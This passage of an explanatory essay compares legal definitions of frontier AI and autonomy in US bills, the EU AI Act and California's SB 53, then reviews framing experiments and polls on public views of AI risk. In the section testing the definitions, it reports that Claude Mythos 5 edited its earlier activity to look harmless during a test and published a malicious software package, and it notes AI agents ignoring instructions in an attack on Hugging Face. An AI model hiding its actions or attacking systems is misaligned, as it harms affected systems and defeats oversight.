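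The bill's main duties apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they meet this definition. Developers of these systems would have to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment or face fines of at least $1 million a day. One purpose of the programme is to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and the definition's vague wording is tolerable there because it doesn't determine whether a company is fined.

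Newer bills leave more decisions to a regulator. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The draft identifies autonomy as the property to regulate, and CAISI would decide how much is acceptable. Like the proposed limits on pretraining loss, a limit on capability growth would need an agreed measure.

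A regulator can revise a number faster than Congress can amend a statute, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The time horizons of AI agents recently doubled about every three and a half months. If that continued, they would double five times before the rules applied, a 32-fold increase. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, which would partly make up for the delay.

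Two other bills rely on independent organisations to verify safety, whereas SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models.

### Autonomy and computing power in the EU AI Act

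The European Union's AI Act makes autonomy part of the definition of an AI system, which must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". An explanatory note in the Act describes this as some degree of independence from human involvement. The Act sets no minimum level, so any amount above zero is enough. A learned spam filter easily qualifies, since it sorts thousands of messages without human involvement.

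For stricter duties, the Act uses a number. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate this before they start, with a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights. A model that uses 200 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the 10²⁶ in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A spam filter with a million parameters and a billion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, less than a billionth of the European threshold.

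The Act also allows for the threshold to be wrong in either direction, since computing power is only a rough guide to capability. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it. The Commission considers the model's level of autonomy, among other factors. Companies can still use the threshold to anticipate whether the rules are likely to apply to them.

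### Acting without human oversight in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One kind of incident it covers is a model acting autonomously, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

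This avoids treating any level of autonomy as dangerous in itself. The law could cover an agent that attacks a power grid unsupervised for ten minutes, but not a filter that sorts mail unsupervised for ten years. But the comparison with human crimes makes intention relevant again. Theft normally requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property, so a court would have to decide what a person behaving like the model would have intended, much like applying Dennett's intentional stance. The cyberattack clause requires no such comparison.

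### Testing the definitions on two systems

Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's security incidents, and a small learned spam filter show how differently the definitions work.

| Definition | Claude Mythos 5 | Learned spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" in the US order | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier model under the June 2026 US order | Very probably, but the benchmark is secret | No |
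| Artificial superintelligence in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Arguable | No |
| AI system in the EU AI Act | Yes | Yes |
| Presumed systemic risk in the EU (over 10²⁵ operations) | Very probably | No |
| Frontier model in SB 53 (over 10²⁶ operations) | Uncertain | No |

It is uncertain whether SB 53 covers Mythos 5, because most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than the law's threshold of 10²⁶. The law counts both pretraining and later training, such as reinforcement learning, so a company can't get under the threshold by shifting work between stages. If Mythos 5 is below the threshold, California's rules on unsupervised conduct don't apply to it, however capable it is.

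The Hawley–Blumenthal definition is arguable for a different reason. Mythos 5 worked for many hours on an open-ended task, but the bill does not specify how long a "long stretch" is. Whether the model matches people across "most domains or tasks" depends on how they are counted. In the British test, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which is an attempt to get around oversight but not a change to its own functions. The bill requires only the potential for such a change, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether the model is superintelligent.

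If SB 53 does cover Mythos 5, the model engaged in the kind of conduct the law describes when it published the malicious software package. This was a cyberattack, and Anthropic discovered it only afterwards. The package reached 15 outside systems, so the damage was presumably far below the law's threshold. But the law covers risk as well as past harm, so Anthropic would have to consider what the same behaviour could have done to a hospital's or power company's systems.

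## What framing does to beliefs about AI risk

A framing effect is a change in belief or preference that comes from how someone describes a matter rather than from new facts about it. Researchers test for one by randomly assigning people to different descriptions and comparing their answers. Random assignment is essential because people ordinarily choose their own metaphors. In the American survey described earlier, people who compared AI to a god tended to trust it more, but they may have chosen that metaphor because they already trusted AI.

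Many studies use "framing" more loosely and change the facts as well as the words. A text about human extinction makes a claim that a text about lost jobs doesn't make. If readers of the two texts give different answers, the claim itself may have persuaded them, rather than the wording.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change beliefs concerns crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. The report described crime as a beast to some readers and as a virus to others, but gave both groups the same statistics. In one of the five experiments, the two versions differed by a single word, and 71% of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as hiring more police, compared with 54% of those who read about a virus.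 If metaphors shifted opinion on AI by the same 17 percentage points, it would matter a great deal whether people heard AI compared to a genie or to the Terminator.

Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers failed to reproduce the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). In four experiments, they added a version of the report with no metaphor, and in two of these they also recorded readers' preferences beforehand. Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement, and the metaphor made no difference.

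Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study. They checked again which policies people associated with each metaphor, ran two new experiments and still found an effect. The two teams' results are compatible if a metaphor sways some people's choice of policy, but only when researchers offer policies that the metaphor clearly suggests. An effect that depends on such details is a weak basis for predicting how one word in a headline will affect readers.

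The dispute also showed that later studies need a group that reads a neutral text on the same subject. Without one, researchers can't separate the effect of a metaphor from the effect of reading about the subject at all.

### Metaphors for AI

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), James Bingaman and colleagues tested how framing affects support for AI. They compared text presenting AI as social progress with text presenting it as a Pandora's box, and they also tested pictures, including menacing AI from films. The film images had no effect on support by themselves.

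This is some evidence against the fear that a Terminator picture beside an article turns readers against AI. Most adults have seen many such pictures, so one more may have no effect. But a picture could leave support for AI unchanged and still give readers the idea that the danger comes from robots with guns.

A much larger American project tested metaphors for bias in AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on data from 8,255 people, 7,867 of whom took part in survey experiments. The others joined a pilot survey, interviews or discussion groups. In the experiments, people read a short message for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions, while a control group answered the questions without reading a message.

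Readers of a message saying that AI "amplifies" society's biases were more likely to understand that AI isn't inherently objective and accurate, but the message only marginally increased their understanding that biased AI can harm people of colour. A second metaphor, that AI "echoes" the biases in its data, helped people see AI's potential for harm when the message also mentioned who holds power in society. In interviews, the researchers had tried comparisons with steroids, a telescope, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves in wood.

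These results show that the messages worked better than no message, but they do not show that the metaphors were the reason. The "amplify" message also explained that an algorithm trained on biased data produces biased results. A reader could have learned that from the explanation without the comparison to an amplifier. The experiments included plain definitions of AI, which would have been a better baseline, but the analysis compared each message with the group that read nothing.

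The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The first round had six messages and five sets of questions, which makes at least 30 comparisons. At the FrameWorks Institute's 5% significance threshold, one or two of those would pass by chance even if no message had any effect (30 × 0.05 = 1.5). The main report also describes the direction of the effects rather than their size, so a campaigner can't tell from it whether "amplify" is worth using over a plain sentence.

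### Human-like language

Objections to describing AI in human terms, including the AP's advice to journalists, rest partly on the assumption that such language changes what readers believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 Americans between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, drawn from news articles, press releases and white papers, about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. They were split into four groups, so that for each subject one group read a version that described the system in human terms and another read a plainer version.

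The text that described language models in human-like terms included the claim that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The plain version had "the mechanisms behind them" in place of that phrase. Recommendation systems were "smart engines" in the human-like version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the plain one.

Everyone answered questions before and after reading. They covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers then calculated:

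effect of human-like wording = (change after the human-like text) − (change after the plain text)

If agreement that people could lose control rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale in one group and by 0.2 in the other, the 0.1-point difference would be due to the wording. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of simply reading about AI, the problem Steen and colleagues had identified.

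When Hou and colleagues combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly supported an effect on the question about teachers.

In the combined results, human-like wording did not noticeably change how people divided responsibility between the user, the developer and the AI system. This held even though the plain text on recommendation systems named the companies that use them, while the human-like text often made the software the subject of the sentence. The finding bears directly on the argument over "rogue", a word that critics say leads readers to blame the machine and excuse the company.

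That weakens the critics' case but doesn't refute it. For language models alone, the results on blaming the user, blaming the AI, and loss of control were inconclusive. The texts also explained how a technology works, whereas a news story about "rogue" agents reports an attack. One of the study's questions about responsibility concerned a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, and people may assign blame differently when software has broken into another company.

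The study could also have missed a small effect. About 360 people read each style of text. By the usual calculation, groups of that size are large enough to reliably detect a difference of at least about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). A smaller effect could still matter across a country. If years of headlines changed the views of 2% of American adults, that would be about 5 million people.

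### A text about catastrophe

A fifth group in the same experiment, 97 people, read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The researchers used this "Doomsday" condition to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's views.

They measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = P(these answers, if the text changed views) / P(these answers, if it didn't)

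Orseau and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to decide whether a moving triangle was an agent or a device. The last column below shows how sure someone should be that views changed, if they started out thinking change and no change equally likely.

| Outcome after the catastrophe articles | Bayes factor | Probability that views changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | 147,324 in favour of a change | Over 99.99% |
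| Confidence in safety testing | 36.87 in favour of a change | 97% |
| Blame on the developer | 3.27 against | 23% |
| Blame on the user | 4.83 against | 17% |
| AI replacing human workers | 7.01 against | 12% |

Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The very large figure in the first row means the change is almost certainly real, but it doesn't measure how large the change was. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, though one might expect such articles to affect that belief most.

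The finding on safety testing is less secure than its Bayes factor indicates. People answered one set of questions about testing before reading and a different set afterwards, and the order of the sets was the same for everyone. If the second set invited more doubtful answers, confidence would appear to fall regardless of what people read. The question about society was identical both times, so its result is more reliable. Even for that question, the analysis compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, not with those of a group that had read something neutral.

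Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to what a text claims than to whether it uses human-like language. This is consistent with a 2024 experiment they cite by Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and others, in which human-like descriptions did not affect people's trust in AI systems overall. Inie and Bender still recommend avoiding such descriptions. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Palm and colleagues as evidence that explicitly risk-focused texts can change how people see AI.

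Reading the catastrophe articles may also have led participants to use somewhat more human-like language when describing a conversation with a chatbot. Most researchers would consider the evidence for this weak (a Bayes factor of 2.67), although the paper calls it strong.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think that warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. Across three experiments, a total of 10,800 people read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

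Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more anyway. This is good evidence that individual readers don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide up. It doesn't settle whether talk of extinction crowds out other subjects in parliaments, newspapers or research budgets, where time and money are limited.

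Some evidence suggests that discussing AI's present harms can also distract people from the threat to human existence. In discussion groups run by the FrameWorks Institute, concrete examples of AI causing injustice in policing, health insurance and child welfare moved the conversation away from that threat. The researchers counted this as a success. But the groups included only 36 people, and people naturally talk about examples they have just heard. The experiment by Hoes and Gilardi is much stronger evidence of what people believe when asked about each risk separately.

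### Whether it mobilises people

A warning can raise concern without making anyone act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The survey covered 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025 and used 18 messages, three on each of six themes.

In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each participant therefore saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 / 18). A message picked as most and least compelling equally often would score about zero.

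Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children were also near the top. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it slightly higher, at fourth of the six.

The method only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so a message about jobs could come first without persuading anybody, and the last-placed theme could still persuade people to act. The survey had no control group and did not measure whether people's beliefs changed or whether they signed anything. The researchers work for advocacy, campaign and policy organisations, which explains why they were more interested in mobilising people than in what people understood, but doesn't make the ranking wrong.

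In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about jobs, the best-performing theme, but rarely connected their own employment to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Concern about children may therefore be a better route to political action than the ranking implies.

They suggest that existential risk got a poor result because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond weakly to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI. A simpler explanation is that many participants found extinction unlikely.

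Their explanation gives a reason to repeat the test. They attribute the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, partly to viewers' knowledge of Hiroshima and of the bombed cities of the Second World War. AI had no comparable event in October 2025. The attack on Hugging Face was very small compared with those bombings, but it gave campaigners a real case of AI agents ignoring their instructions, and messages about it might work better than ones about nanomachines.

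### How the wording of a question moves a poll

Polls ask people what they already think, so differences in wording can look like differences in opinion. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys for Our World in Data. The table gives his figures for three of them. The share of negative answers in the Gallup survey comes from Semafor, and the last row comes from Texas Scorecard (2026).

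| Survey, 2026 | Choice offered | Negative | Positive | Negative answers per positive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Gallup, May | More harm, more good, or a middle answer | Nearly 40% | 9% | About 4 |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% | 1.6 |
| Quinnipiac, March | Concern and excitement in separate questions | 80% | 35% | 2.3 |

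Gallup and Quinnipiac asked similar questions about AI's harms and benefits, but the positive share was almost four times as high in Quinnipiac's poll. The most likely reason is that Gallup offered a middle answer, and about half of its respondents gave neither of the other two answers. Quinnipiac also asked about people's day-to-day lives, which may make respondents think of a useful chatbot more readily than a national problem.

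Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, whereas Quinnipiac asks about each separately, so people can report both. Since 80% and 35% add up to 115%, at least 15% of Quinnipiac's respondents were both concerned and excited. Citing only Pew's 9% could suggest that hardly anyone finds AI exciting.

The choice of topic changes the result even within one polling organisation. Landymore's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* reports another Pew survey in which 16% expected AI to have a positive impact. Offering a "not sure" option also matters, since a survey researcher told 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of people choose it on some questions about AI.

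In all five surveys, however, negative answers outnumbered positive ones, so the direction of opinion doesn't depend on the wording. Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random, because anyone can join an opt-in panel. In one opt-in poll he cites, a fifth of American adults under 30 appeared to believe that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

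The experiments above mostly used opt-in participants. This is a bigger problem for the message test, which ranks what the whole sample preferred, than for comparisons between randomly formed groups, which contain the same kinds of people.

### Polls about extinction

Wording matters even more for questions about human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled from 29 May to 3 June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In September, 73% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

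The summer's incidents came between the two polls, but they can't be assumed to explain the 46-point gap, because the questions also differed. Saying whether an outcome is "likely" requires judging its probability. People can be "concerned" about a risk without having any view of how large it is, and "could potentially" covers even very unlikely outcomes. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction should answer no to the first question and could sensibly answer yes to the second.

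Headlines also add their own wording to poll results. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the word "fear". On the same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Seeing a moderate risk is a judgement about the world, which a person can make without feeling afraid.

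Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids most of these problems. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now among American liberals, while it went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Changes in how the media described AI could have contributed to the rise among liberals, but so could party politics or AI's growing abilities, and a poll can't separate their effects.

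### Opinion before and after the incidents

Quinnipiac asked its question about harm and good in March and September, before and after the summer's security incidents. The share who expected more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, a difference within the range of chance, and the share who expected more good stayed at 34%. Months of headlines about "rogue" agents therefore had no visible effect on this general judgement.

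The longer trend suggests an earlier turning point. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 52% again in June 2026. Most of the rise came in the year after ChatGPT's release, when people first used such systems themselves. Pew's latest survey ended before the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't measure how the incidents affected opinion.

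People may have changed their minds about AI agents in particular without changing their overall view. The September Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. A majority, 52%, shared Franzen's fear of malicious people with capable tools, while 33% chose autonomous agents. The coverage of runaway agents had not made them the main worry, but without an earlier answer to the same question, we can't tell whether the 33% was higher than before.

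### Concern and support for policy

People can worry about a risk without making it a priority. In the poll reported by Jain, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two. The headline says they "don't care", but the question only measured priorities. A voter who can't pay the rent may put the economy and housing first and still care about extinction.

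Support for regulation, by contrast, is broad. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Because the question included this tradeoff, the figure is more informative than approval of "safety" alone. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

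Pollsters have asked about the pace of AI development in several ways. In October, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered the option of stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, 30% chose it, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down.

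More people supported safety standards (86%) than were concerned about human survival (73%), and far more than thought extinction likely (27%). Some supporters must therefore have had other reasons, such as worries about jobs or fraud, or distrust of AI companies. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Campaigners for regulation don't need to convince the public that superintelligence will kill everyone, and support for regulation is not evidence that the public believes it will.

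### What the studies reveal about understanding

Very few of these studies measured whether people understood AI. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 45% of Americans said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier, and 19% said they knew hardly anything. People were rating their own knowledge, so someone who had learned about AI only from films such as *The Terminator* could give themselves a high rating.

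Hou and colleagues gave everyone a reading test, but used it only to exclude people who had not followed the text. Of the 200 people who read the plain text on language models, 38 failed, compared with 25 of the 200 who read the version with human-like language. This difference could be due to chance, and there was almost no difference for the texts on recommendation systems. If the difference is real, removing human-like language may make a text slightly harder to follow.

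Of the experiments described here, only those by the FrameWorks Institute measured knowledge of AI as an outcome. In the pilot survey, 250 people rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", before and after reading a one-sentence definition of AI. Their answers improved on average, and 21% said their understanding had changed. Since everyone read some definition, part of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

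Deciding which answers count as correct is a more serious problem. The FrameWorks Institute treats the idea of AI as an existential threat as a misconception and recommends telling people that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In interviews and discussion groups, this reassured participants who had thought AI could take over. But none of the three conditions for loss of control requires consciousness. People who stopped worrying for this reason may have corrected a belief about consciousness but drawn an unsupported conclusion about risk.

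The accuracy of some survey statements has also changed with the technology. The statement that AI "can do everything it needs on its own" was clearly false in 2022. It is still false, since people build the computers and set the tasks, but OpenAI's agents worked for days without supervision in July 2026. A respondent who now partly agrees may be better informed than one who strongly disagrees.

All of the experiments and several of the polls took place before the incidents. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported the survey in the last row of the table.

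| Study | Fieldwork or publication | Main outcomes | After the incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Published 2021 | Support for AI | No |
| FrameWorks Institute, survey experiments | July 2022 to March 2023 | Understanding and support for policy | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Published 2025 | Concern | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | October 2025 | Preferred message | No |
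| Hou and colleagues | January to May 2026 | Concern, blame and confidence in testing | No |
| Jain | May to June 2026 | Perceived likelihood and priority | No |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | Concern against excitement | No |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concern, trust and support for policy | Yes |
| ABC News | October 2026 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Yes |

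The incidents allow a better test of understanding because investigators have established much of what happened. Researchers could give two groups the same account of the Hugging Face attack, with "went rogue" in one version and "broke its instructions" in the other. They could then ask what the agents were trying to achieve, whether OpenAI had allowed their method, and who had set the impossible tasks. Each group would need about 1,570 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in correct answers. That is more than four times as many as read each style of text in the experiment on human-like language.
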